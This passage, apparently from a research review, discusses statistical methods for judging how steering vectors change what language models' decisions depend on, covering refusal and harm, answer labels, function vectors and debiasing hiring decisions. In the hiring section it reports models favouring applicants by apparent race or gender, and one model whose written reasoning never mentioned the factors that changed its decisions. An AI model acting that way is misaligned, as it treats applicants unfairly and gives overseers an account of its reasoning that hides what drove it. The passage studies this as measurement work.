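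The prompts probably also start from different log-odds. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged a behaviour, then steered with a vector built without those instructions. The more the instructions had changed the model's unsteered answers, the less of the vector's effect tended to carry over, although the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen).

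A balanced experiment can measure how much each explanation contributes. In the invented example below, each request has a harmless and a harmful version. Each version has several paraphrases, and the answers are presented in both orders. Steering raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.5 on average, and its effect has a variance of 1.

| Source of variation | How the effect of steering varies | Contribution to variance |
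|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | Differs by 1.1 between the two orders | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | Standard deviation of 0.5 within a request | 0.25 |
| Harm | Differs by 0.4 between harmless and harmful | 0.04 |
| Other differences between requests | Standard deviation of 0.64 | 0.41 |

A factor with two equally common levels adds to the variance of the effects the square of half the difference between the mean effects at those levels. For harm, that difference is 0.4, so it adds 0.2² = 0.04. If the effects follow a bell curve, 31% of the prompts move the wrong way. Removing the influence of harm would barely lower that figure, so the reversals are almost no evidence about harm. More generally, a large spread of effects is poor evidence that any particular factor alters the effect of steering. A factor that explains little of the spread may still be important, and a change of 0.4 in the dependence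 on harm could matter in practice.

Tan and colleagues similarly calculated how much of the variance came from the order of the answers and how much more came from whether "Yes" or "No" stood for the behaviour. These two features explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

Uncontrolled differences between tasks can also hide a relationship. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether steering works better when applying a model's final output step to its middle layers already gives the right answer. Across tasks that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Across 24 sets of two-answer prompts with consistent templates, it was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

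### When the starting value is noisy

If the refusal rates measured without steering are noisy, plotting the change in each prompt's rate against its rate without steering will show a relationship even when steering does nothing. A prompt that happens to get an unusually low rate the first time will tend to get a higher one the next time, and the increase will look like an effect of steering.

If steering has the same effect on every prompt, the expected slope is

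slope = −(noise variance) / (true variance + noise variance)

Suppose the true refusal rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the experimenter samples ten answers per prompt in each condition. The true variance is 0.04 and the noise variance is about 0.021, so the slope is −0.34. Even if the vector has no effect, the refusal rate would appear to rise by about 10 points on prompts that the model refused in two of ten unsteered answers, and to fall by about 10 points on prompts that it refused in eight. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that steering makes the model less decisive.

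The solution is to collect two separate batches of unsteered answers, one for the starting rate and one for calculating the change, so that the two quantities don't share the same errors. Noise in the starting rate still makes a real relationship look weaker, by about a third in this example.

Reading the probabilities directly removes sampling noise. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed it from written answers by having the model always choose the most probable next token. The study also reran the unsteered model at strength 0 on the same system, because the original unsteered answers came from different software that might have produced slightly different text.

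Even if the log-odds of refusal before steering are measured exactly, adding them to the regression changes what it tests. Harm usually raises these log-odds, so holding them constant removes any influence harm has on the effect of steering through them. The regression then tests whether harm alters the effect of steering for other reasons.

### Searching with a causal forest

Testing a few chosen factors will miss any that the researcher did not think of. A causal forest searches many features at once for groups in which a treatment has different effects. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the method for data in which each person either receives a treatment or does not. For steering, the features might be the prompt's length, topic, level of harm and order of answers:

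1. Draw a random subset of the prompts and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, try splitting the prompts on every feature and keep the split that best separates large effects from small ones. Split the resulting groups in the same way until they are small.
3. Use the second half to estimate the effect of steering in each final group.
4. Repeat the process with many random subsets and average the estimates for each prompt.

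A common rule for step 2 scores each split by

(share of prompts in group 1) × (share in group 2) × (difference in effect)²

Splitting the prompts in half by harm, with a difference of 0.4 between the halves, gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.04, the same as harm's contribution to the variance above. Separating 5% of the prompts from the rest gives a score of only 0.03, even if the difference is 0.8. The rule therefore tends to give higher scores to splits between large groups than to splits that separate a small, extreme group.

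Statisticians call the use of separate halves "honest" estimation. It prevents the exaggeration that arises when researchers search for an effect and measure it on the same data.

Honesty, however, leaves less data for each step. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) shows, in a simple example where only one feature matters, that a tree using all the data for both steps finds that feature more often than an honest tree. Its overall bias is smaller, even though it exaggerates the effect when it finds the right feature. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to predict individual effects equally well. A company that only wants to predict where steering will work might reasonably skip honesty and check the predictions on new prompts. A researcher reporting how much a feature changes the effect of steering needs separate data, because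 exaggeration would bias the reported number.

### What changes when both outcomes are visible

In a medical trial, nobody sees the same patient's outcome both with and without the treatment. Wager and Athey explain that researchers therefore cannot train a prediction method directly on individual effects or check its predictions against them.

An experimenter can run the same prompt with and without steering and subtract one result from the other. They can then train a random forest, or any other prediction method, to predict this difference from features of the prompt, and measure its errors on new prompts. To study how steering changes what decisions depend on, they can calculate the difference in differences, *D*, for each minimal pair and look for features that predict *D*, such as the topic of the request.

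Running each prompt both with and without steering also makes the estimates more precise. Suppose the log-odds of refusal have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts before steering, and the effect of steering has an independent standard deviation of 1. If we run 100 prompts with steering and a different 100 without it, the estimated average effect has a standard error of about 0.30. If we run all 200 both ways, the standard error falls to 0.07, but this takes twice as many runs.

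But a search over many features can still mistake chance for a pattern, even when the experimenter knows the exact effect on each prompt.

### A factor that fails on new prompts

A hypothetical search shows how this happens. A researcher measures the effect of steering on 200 prompts and tests 40 yes-or-no features, each true of half the prompts. Only the harm feature changes the effect, increasing it by 0.4 log-odds. The effects have a standard deviation of about 1 within each half, so the standard error of the difference between halves is 0.14. On average, about two of the 39 irrelevant features will be significant at the 5% level. The table shows the three significant features and their results on 200 new prompts.

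| Feature | Difference in effect, search prompts | Difference in effect, new prompts | 95% interval, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a number | 0.36 | 0.05 | −0.23 to 0.33 |
| Harmful request | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.70 |
| Names a person | −0.29 | 0.08 | −0.20 to 0.36 |

On the new prompts, the effect of harm remains, but the estimated effect of containing a number almost disappears. Containing a number had looked like the most important feature in the search (*p* = 0.01), and it would have been easy to invent a reason, perhaps that numbers make a request seem more specific.

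Combining all 400 prompts would not be a good test, because half of the evidence would come from the prompts that made the researcher notice the feature. The average difference for prompts with numbers would be about 0.21 with a standard error of 0.10, which is still just significant.

The new prompts also need new templates, as in any held-out test. Even a feature that passes this test may only be correlated with the real cause, as hair colour was in VanderWeele's drug example. The next step is to write minimal pairs of prompts, with and without the feature, and measure *D* on them.

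### Testing whether the predictions are any good

With dozens of features, a forest may predict effects without relying much on any one of them. In that case, the researcher can test the predictions as a whole. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, developed tests that work with any prediction method. The researcher trains the method on one part of the data, then uses the other part to fit

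true effect = *a* + *b* × (predicted effect − average prediction)

Here *a* is the average effect, and *b* measures how well the predictions track the differences between prompts. If *b* is 0, the predictions have no linear relationship with the true effects. If it is 1, differences in the predictions match differences in the true effects on average. If it is 0.3, the true differences are in the predicted direction on average but less than a third as large. In one of Chernozhukov and colleagues' examples, a forest predicted different effects for different people although the true effect was zero for everyone. The line fitted on separate data was much flatter than the forest's predictions.

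In an ordinary trial, researchers can't observe the treatment's effect on each person, so the method needs a substitute. If half the people receive the treatment, multiplying their outcomes by 2 and everyone else's by −2 gives numbers whose average equals the average treatment effect. These numbers are very noisy, so Chernozhukov and colleagues add other terms to the regression to reduce the noise. With a language model, researchers can instead use the measured difference between each prompt's results with and without steering.

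A second test sorts the held-out prompts into groups, perhaps five, from the smallest predicted effect to the largest, and compares the average true effect in each. This comparison can show that a method identifies a few prompts where steering backfires but cannot distinguish among the rest. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) shows how to calculate the uncertainty of these group averages. It also warns that prediction methods may miss real differences when there are many features and few observations. Similar averages across the groups therefore do not prove that steering affects every prompt equally.

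Sometimes only the order matters, for example when a developer wants to steer the prompts that will respond best. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) describes a test that uses only the ranking. For each share *u* of the prompts, starting with those with the largest predicted effects, it calculates

gain(*u*) = average effect in the top share *u* − average effect in all prompts

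Suppose steering adds 0.5 log-odds on average across all prompts, 1.1 in the top-ranked tenth and 0.7 in the top-ranked half. The gain for each group is its average effect minus the overall average, so the gains are 0.6 and 0.2, and the gain for all prompts is always 0. The test takes a weighted average of the gains over all values of *u*, the fraction of top-ranked prompts included. If the ranking is no better than chance, the expected value of this weighted average is zero.

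The test ignores the size of the predictions, so a forest can pass it even if its predicted effects are ten times too large. The regression would reveal this error, since *b* would be about 0.1. Neither test shows which feature is responsible. A forest could rank prompts correctly by their length or the order of their answers, even if the researcher hoped it had learned something about harm.

### Interactions that do not follow a straight line

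When a factor has many levels, the usual regression assumes that the effect of steering changes by the same amount at each step. *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models?* (Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu, 2019) re-examined 46 interactions from 22 political science articles and found that the equivalent assumption often failed, and that many estimates relied on ranges with little or no data.

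The moved threshold from the section on response curves shows what can go wrong. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 raised the refusal rate by these amounts:

| Level of harm | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual increase (points) | 4 | 22 | 46 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Increase according to a straight line (points) | 23 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 10 |

Steering has almost no effect on completely harmless requests, although the line puts its largest effect there. Most of the increase comes in the middle of the range.

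Hainmueller and colleagues recommend dividing the factor into three ranges and estimating the effect separately in each. In this example, the average effects would be 13 points for low harm, 34 for medium and about 3 for high, which do not lie on a line. A more flexible version estimates the effect at every level of harm, giving nearby observations the most weight. Measuring refusal in log-odds would also solve the problem here, because the threshold shift adds 2 to the log-odds at every level.

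The other check is whether there is enough data at each level of the factor. Many of the studies that Hainmueller and colleagues examined had few observations, or no comparable ones, at some levels. Running every prompt with and without steering gives a comparison at every level that has prompts, but some levels may still have too few prompts. If only six of 200 requests have a harm level above 8, a straight line will estimate the effect at level 10 mostly from milder requests. A histogram of the harm levels beneath the plot of effects shows where requests are sparse. The researcher can then write more requests for that range or limit the claim to the range with enough data.

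### Steering that depends on the input by design

Some methods respond to the uneven effects of steering by changing the intervention from prompt to prompt. Lee and colleagues' conditional steering, which switches a refusal vector on only for prompts that appear harmful, is one example. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a continuous control instead. They train a classifier at each layer to distinguish activations from unwanted text, such as toxic comments, from those of neutral text. Its output *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much steering each token receives:

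new activation = (1 − *g*) × original activation + *g* × steered activation

This creates an interaction even if the model responds to the vector in the same way on every prompt. Suppose full steering adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal, the effect scales linearly with steering strength, and *g* is 0.1 for harmless requests and 0.9 for harmful ones. Steering then adds 0.2 for harmless requests and 1.8 for harmful ones, a difference in differences of 1.6. If the experimenter fixes *g* at 0.5 for both, steering adds 1 in each case and the interaction disappears. Measuring *D* with *g* fixed therefore tests how the model itself responds, while letting *g* vary tests the combined system.

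Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also describe a version that trains the classifiers and the steering together. When training aimed only to make activations from unwanted text resemble those from acceptable text, *g* rose close to 1 for every input, so the method steered everything. They had to add a penalty for altering neutral text, and this penalty, rather than the vector, made the steering selective.

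A developer may not care whether the selectivity comes from the model or the controller. If the complete system refuses harmful requests more often and still answers harmless ones, its decisions do depend more on whether a request is harmful. But the developer cannot conclude that the same is true of the underlying model, because removing the controller would also remove the selectivity.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, vary the direction of steering instead of its strength. They cluster the activations for wanted and unwanted answers, then pair the clusters to get two to six directions for each part of the model they steer. For each new input, they use the direction that best matches the current activation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the combined score for truthful and informative answers was on average 9.9% higher than with the best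 fixed-direction method.

The improvement suggests that different questions benefit from different directions, which fits Braun and colleagues' finding that training differences often point in different directions. It does not show that steering changed how the model's decisions depend on any feature of a question, because questions that differ in that feature may also have received different vectors. An experimenter could test this by applying each direction to both versions of every minimal pair and calculating *D* for each direction.

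## Checking whether steering acts on a meaning, an answer label or a stored value

Researchers can attribute a real interaction to the wrong variable. The vector in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* favoured whichever answer the model already preferred. If a vector did the same with refusal, it would raise refusals of harmful requests and lower refusals of harmless ones, because the model already tends to refuse the former and answer the latter. The difference in differences would be positive and no change of scale could remove it, even though the vector would not be acting on harm.

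To tell whether a vector acts on harm or amplifies the model's preferences, the experimenter needs harmful requests that the model usually answers. The vector should make the model more likely to refuse them if it acts on harm, and less likely if it amplifies preferences.

### Giving the answer labels new meanings

In a multiple-choice experiment, each meaning is paired with an answer letter, so a vector built from the answers may steer the model towards the meaning, the letter or both. Gao and colleagues separated the two by building each vector once and then changing what the letters stood for. They used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depends on a detail. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

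The vectors were built with A always meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, so the vector from taboo to expected might favour either the judgement "expected" or the letter C. Reassigning the letters so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal would help distinguish these possibilities. Steering should then favour A over B if the vector acts on meanings, but C over A if it acts on letters.

The table gives the average change in log-odds for four models and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected), after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

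| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect following the original letters | Effect following the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In every arrangement except the original, the effect followed the letters more than the meanings. With the original labels, both columns measure the same thing, so a researcher who tested only that arrangement could not have noticed this.

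The meanings also had some influence. With only three letters, a push towards C and away from A also changes the comparison between A and B. A vector that acted only on letters would therefore give a meaning effect of about −1.5 in the two arrangements where every meaning has a new letter (the second and third rows), but the measured average was −0.65. If the two influences add, the estimates from these rows are about 3.6 for the letters and 1.2 for the meanings. Their sum, 4.8, is close to the 4.63 measured with the original labels.

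The vector might also favour a position in the list, such as the third row, rather than the letter C shown there. To separate these possibilities, Gao and colleagues combined all six assignments of meanings with three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six row orders, for 108 conditions. In one condition, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the rows appear in the order Z, X, Y. The vector from taboo to expected should favour X over Y if it follows meanings, Z over X if it follows the original place in the set of labels (third over first), and Y over Z if it follows the original row (again third over first).

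| Model | Effect following the meaning | Effect following the original label | Effect following the original row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The label mattered more than the row in all four models, and more than the meaning in all but Qwen, where the meaning mattered most. Much of the label effect depended on the particular letters. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.7 with A/B/C to 1.0 with X/Y/Z and 0.3 with numbers.

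Confusion about the new labels does not seem to explain these results. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs of situations that the unsteered model had judged correctly under all six assignments of A, B and C. The label effect was still larger than the meaning effect.

### Where the preference for labels comes from

Gao and colleagues traced the label effect to a small part of each vector. They calculated the directions in which changing the activations would most alter the scores of A, B and C relative to one another, then split each vector into the part along those directions and the remainder. The part along those directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the label effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%.

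Gao and colleagues made the original vectors from activations recorded at the end of the prompt, after the model had read the answer options. When they recorded the activations before the options appeared, the label effect fell by 98%. But the new vectors had almost no effect on the meanings either, so avoiding the label was not enough to produce a vector for the judgement.

The results for other tasks were mixed. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the labels had the larger effect on average under all five reassignments, although meaning again had the larger effect in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where a model judges actions as bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger effect on average under all five. This may be due to the layer as well as the task, because the Social Chemistry experiment steered an earlier layer than the NormBank experiment in three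 of the four models. When Gao and colleagues steered halfway through the models on NormBank, meaning also had a slightly larger effect than the labels.

Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by building a vector for each of the six ways to assign letters to the answers, averaging the vectors and rescaling the result to the original length. With these balanced vectors, meaning outweighed the label in Llama and Gemma as well as Qwen, and in Mistral the label outweighed meaning only slightly. The effect fell from 4.62 to 1.26 with the original letters, but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to answer with the word itself.

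Vectors built from a model's successes and failures can also pick up a label. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to essentially every logic problem. The model was nearly always right when the conclusion followed from the premises and always wrong when the conclusion contradicted them. The difference between its successes and failures was therefore almost the same as the difference between the two labels.

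When Yuan and Vlachos steered only the contradiction problems, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. When they applied the same vector to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" to many of them. The vector had made that label more likely without helping the model tell the two kinds of problem apart, which only a test on both kinds could show.

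### Labels, written answers and changed dependence

If both versions of a minimal pair use the same letters and the experimenter measures the difference in differences in log-odds, a constant push towards one letter cancels out. However, the push may differ between contexts, so it may not cancel completely.

Gao and colleagues measured this with pairs such as the chef and the engineer. They calculated how much more strongly the model favoured "expected" over "taboo" for the chef than for the engineer, with and without steering, and subtracted the effect of random vectors. With the original letters, steering reduced this difference by an average of 0.86 across the four models. After they swapped the meanings of A and C, the reduction was only 0.18. When the model answered in words, steering increased the difference by 0.10. The sizes of these changes can't be compared between letters and words,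 but their directions can, and the direction depended on the answer format. A researcher who used only the original letters would have reported that steering made judgements depend less on context.

The vectors moved the average judgement a long way, but they did not make it depend more on the detail that should decide it. The models got no better at telling the contexts apart in any format. Relative to random vectors, the share of pairs they ranked correctly fell by 1.5 percentage points with the original letters and by 0.2 to 0.6 points in the other formats.

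Multiple-choice results may also not hold for written replies. Gao and colleagues tested the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues published for three behaviours in Llama 2. Three language models scored 918 written replies on a scale from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 180.

| Behaviour | Multiple-choice answers | Written replies (change in score, 95% interval) |
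|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increased | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | Increased | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | No increase | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The refusal vector strongly favoured the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not make written refusals more common. The sycophancy vector, which is meant to make a model put agreement ahead of truth, did the reverse. The two tests used different steering strengths, so only the directions of the effects can be compared.

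### Editing a value that the model has stored

Shih and colleagues asked what evidence would show that an edit changes something the model computes with, rather than just its answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle with simple rules, so they knew what should follow from any edit.

The puzzle has two visible bits and one hidden bit, all starting at 0. The rules below are one way to write a version of it:

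- Move Q flips the first visible bit. If that bit was 1, Q also flips the hidden bit.
- Move T flips the second visible bit. If the first visible bit is 1, T also flips the hidden bit.
- Move W undoes Q.

Starting from (00, 0), Q followed by T leads to (10, 0) and then (11, 1). T followed by Q leads to (01, 0) and then (11, 0). The visible bits end up the same but the hidden bit differs, so a model cannot work out the hidden bit by counting moves and has to track their order. Shih and colleagues trained the model to write down the state after every move.

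Suppose the model has just written (10, 0). The researchers change its activations at the hidden bit to look like those for a 1, but leave the written 0 in place. The correct next state now depends on whether the model uses the written 0 or the 1 in its activations.

| Next move | If the model uses the written state (10, 0) | If the model uses the edited state (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| T | (11, 1) | (11, 0) |
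| W | (00, 0) | (00, 1) |

The edit changed the activations along 16 of 3,584 directions. The next hidden bit matched the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other. Edits of the same kind along random directions produced a match about 2% of the time, because the model continued from the written state.

An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular next answer could produce some of these matches. Shih and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the edit the same and changing the next move. In the table, the edited state should lead to a hidden bit of 0 after T but 1 after W. The model gave the answer for the actual move 57 percentage points more often than the answer for the alternative move in one version, and 68 points more often in the other.

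Another test copied in an activation from a different prompt, where the model had really been in the edited state but had faced a different move, which led to a different next answer. If the activation carried that answer, the model should have repeated it, but it followed the current move 80% of the time in one version and 90% in the other.

These tests can't distinguish a changed stored bit from some other change that reverses the outcome of the next step, because in this puzzle flipping the hidden bit always flips the next hidden bit, whatever the move. They do rule out a fixed push towards one answer, because such a push would not change with the move.

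The results were stronger in Mistral-7B, where the next bit matched the edited state 93% and 94% of the time. But the edit worked only in models trained to write down every state. In models trained only on final answers, the match was close to the 50% expected by chance. When Qwen wrote the earlier states itself, the edit worked less well in one version (66%) than in the other (90%). The experiments show that a model can use a stored value after it has been edited, but these models had been trained to store it in a known place.

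### Function vectors and the size of a natural change

A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as translating a word into Spanish. Researchers start with prompts that contain examples of the task and find the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer. (An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens.) They then average what those heads add to the activations and use the result as the function vector.

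Shih and colleagues first tried this method on the puzzle. Their function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% from editing the stored bit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay along the directions that held the stored bit, so the two interventions changed the activations very differently despite having similar effects on the answers.

They then tested two ordinary language tasks: changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each correct prompt had a shuffled counterpart in which the example answers no longer matched, so *dog* might be paired with *gato* and *cat* with *perro*. The difference between the model's activations on the two prompts is the natural change that comes with performing the task.

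If a function vector works by recreating the model's natural activation, then copying that activation into the shuffled prompt should also work, and adding a vector as small as the natural change should too. The table shows how much each intervention favoured the right answer over an alternative. A score of 1 equals the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at every later layer, which gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

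| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

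Neither prediction held. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size. This is roughly what we would expect if the effect is proportional to length, since 0.54 divided by 77 is 0.007, the value measured in Qwen before rounding. The near-zero results therefore show only that a natural-sized step in the vectors' direction does very little, not that the direction is useless.

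*MoRFI* (2026), which steered Llama 3.1 8B to restore knowledge after fine-tuning, reports smaller ratios, with effective interventions about two to four times as large as the average change in activations that fine-tuning had caused.

The last three rows test whether any vector of that length would have worked. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about whether the vector carries information about the past tense.

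Shih and colleagues also ran a relabelling test like the one on NormBank. They gave the right answer one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the swap on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The effect of steering did not follow the swap, so the vectors were not simply promoting whichever answer was correct.

Shih and colleagues tested each model on one task, at one layer and one steering strength, which they chose because steering worked well there. The contrast between Qwen and Llama could therefore be due to the task or the layer rather than the model. They also copied in activations only at the last token of the prompt and left those at the shuffled examples unchanged. Information about the task may be stored at those earlier tokens or spread over several layers.

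Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors also encode the format of the prompts used to build them. Vectors for the same relation, such as "opposite of", pointed in almost unrelated directions when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Adding the open-ended vector to Llama 3.1 70B as it responded to the word "salty" raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the multiple-choice vector instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, apparently because brackets surrounded the answer letters.

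Opiełka and colleagues then built vectors from different attention heads, chosen because they responded similarly to the same relation in every format. These vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. They usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, so a researcher may have to accept a weaker effect to get a vector that works across formats.

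### Choosing control directions

Steering with a random vector of the same length shows the effect of an arbitrary change of that size, but one random vector is not enough because others might have different effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the single random vector lowered the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, though the real vectors had much larger effects. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by using hundreds of control directions.

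Comparing a steering vector with random ones, even many of them, can't show whether it acts on the intended concept or a related one, because random vectors contain nothing to do with either. For example, a vector meant to make a model reason like a utilitarian might just make it talk about ethics. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used a stricter control by building vectors in the same way for two rival concepts: utilitarianism, which judges acts by the welfare they produce, and Kantian ethics, which judges them by the rules they follow. They then scored every reply for both kinds of reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1.

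Asking for one framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, separating the two by 0.75 to 1 point. But steering towards either framework moved both scores in the same direction. In the main experiment, the effects of the two steering vectors differed by less than 0.08 in all three models, and the steered replies were often identical word for word. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some framework, and only 5% to 8% of its squared length distinguished one framework from the other.

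The main experiment used fairly weak steering, but even when Xu and Sun doubled the vectors' natural size, pairs of framework vectors reached at most about a sixth of the separation that prompting achieved. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the same test at that strength, so it is possible for vectors to pass. The evidence on ethics comes from only 32 situations, and the language models that scored the replies agreed only weakly about Kantian reasoning.

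A rudeness vector might be a suitable comparison for the harm vector in tests of refusal. If the rudeness vector increased refusal's dependence on harm as much as the harm vector did, the effect would probably come from something the two vectors share, such as a general tendency to find fault with requests.

Reporting a vector's length relative to the activations it changes also helps, because the same steering strength can make a small change in one layer and a huge one in another. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) divides the change in the activation by the activation's original length, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a similar ratio. Neither ratio replaces a comparison with the natural change. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, the natural change was so small that a vector many times larger could still be small relative to the whole activation.

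Different claims about a change in dependence need different controls:

| Claim | Control | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The change is more than the effect of an arbitrary push | Many random directions of equal length | They often produce as large a change in dependence |
| The change concerns the meaning of the answer | The same vector with reassigned labels, and written replies | The change disappears or reverses |
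| The change comes from the named concept | Vectors of equal length for rival concepts | A rival vector produces the same change |
| Steering recreates an activation the model normally uses | A copied activation and a natural-sized vector | Only a much larger vector works |
| Steering changes a stored value | The same edit followed by different operations | The answer does not change with the operation |

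In a control that recreated activations, Xu and Sun gave the last token of a neutral prompt the activations it would have had under an instruction to use one framework, at every layer. This reproduced the instructed model's probabilities for the next token, but the full reply showed at most a tenth of the separation that the instruction produced. When given the instruction, the model apparently kept drawing on it as it wrote. A natural-sized edit at one token can fail for this reason even if the model represents the concept clearly elsewhere.

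How natural a change is depends on more than the length of the step. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steered answers to questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. As in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, following a curved path through the activations disturbed the outputs less than moving in a straight line.

### Changed behaviour without a known mechanism

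A well-measured difference in differences is enough to support the claim that steering changed how much refusal depends on harm, because that claim is about outputs. It is enough even if the steering vector was 77 times as long as any natural change, or if nobody knows how the later layers processed it.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors pointing in clearly different directions could have indistinguishable effects on what a model writes. The vectors reliably changed behaviour as intended, but the paper concludes that behaviour alone cannot show that a vector represents a particular concept.

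Most of the controls in the table don't require knowing the mechanism either. Reassigning labels, scoring written replies and comparing rival vectors all mean changing the experiment and measuring the outputs again. These controls show how far the behavioural claim extends. If a company uses a model only to sort messages into categories A, B and C, with meanings that never change, a vector that acts on the letters may be sufficient, but it would be useless in a product where the model replies in sentences.

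Knowing the mechanism would mainly help researchers predict what steering does in untested conditions. Shih and colleagues had evidence that their model used the edited bit, so they could predict the model's next state for a move they had not yet tried. A researcher who knows only that a vector increased the effect of harm in 200 minimal pairs has no comparable basis for predicting the vector's effect in a long conversation, and would have to test it there.

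## Interventions meant to remove or switch a dependence

Some researchers try to change what a model's decisions depend on. They may want hiring decisions to stop depending on race, or answers to come from a document instead of the model's memory. They have to show both that the intended dependence changed and that the useful ones remained. Most of the studies below check the intended change more carefully.

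### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models about 110 real résumés for information technology jobs and asked whether to interview each applicant. They varied the names and pronouns so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

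With a short prompt, four open models showed race gaps of 2 percentage points or less in hiring decisions. When the prompt also contained Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap rose to almost 12 points in one model. The gaps favoured Black and female applicants. Three commercial models developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting. These disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The effect of race on the decisions therefore varied with the rest of the prompt, so a debiasing method that works with one prompt may fail with another.

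Testing for a dependence requires comparing the model's decisions, because its written reasoning can omit a factor that affects them. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés when the apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, the method that Marshall and colleagues had applied to refusal. For race, they averaged the activations for White-associated and Black-associated prompts in a separate, synthetic dataset. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction **u**. The midpoint between the two groups' average positions along **u** is *b*. The edit replaces each activation **h** with

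**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u** − *b*) × **u**

Suppose the White average is 5 and the Black average is 1, so the midpoint *b* is 3. The edit moves applicants at 4.5 and 0.5 to 3. Adding a steering vector would move both by the same amount and leave them 4 units apart. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and token. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

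Removing a dependence also has an advantage over steering decisions to offset the gap it causes, because the gap can change direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that the racial gap had reversed between older and newer ones. Steering that offset the gap in the older models would widen it in the newer ones.

### Could the gap have closed for another reason?

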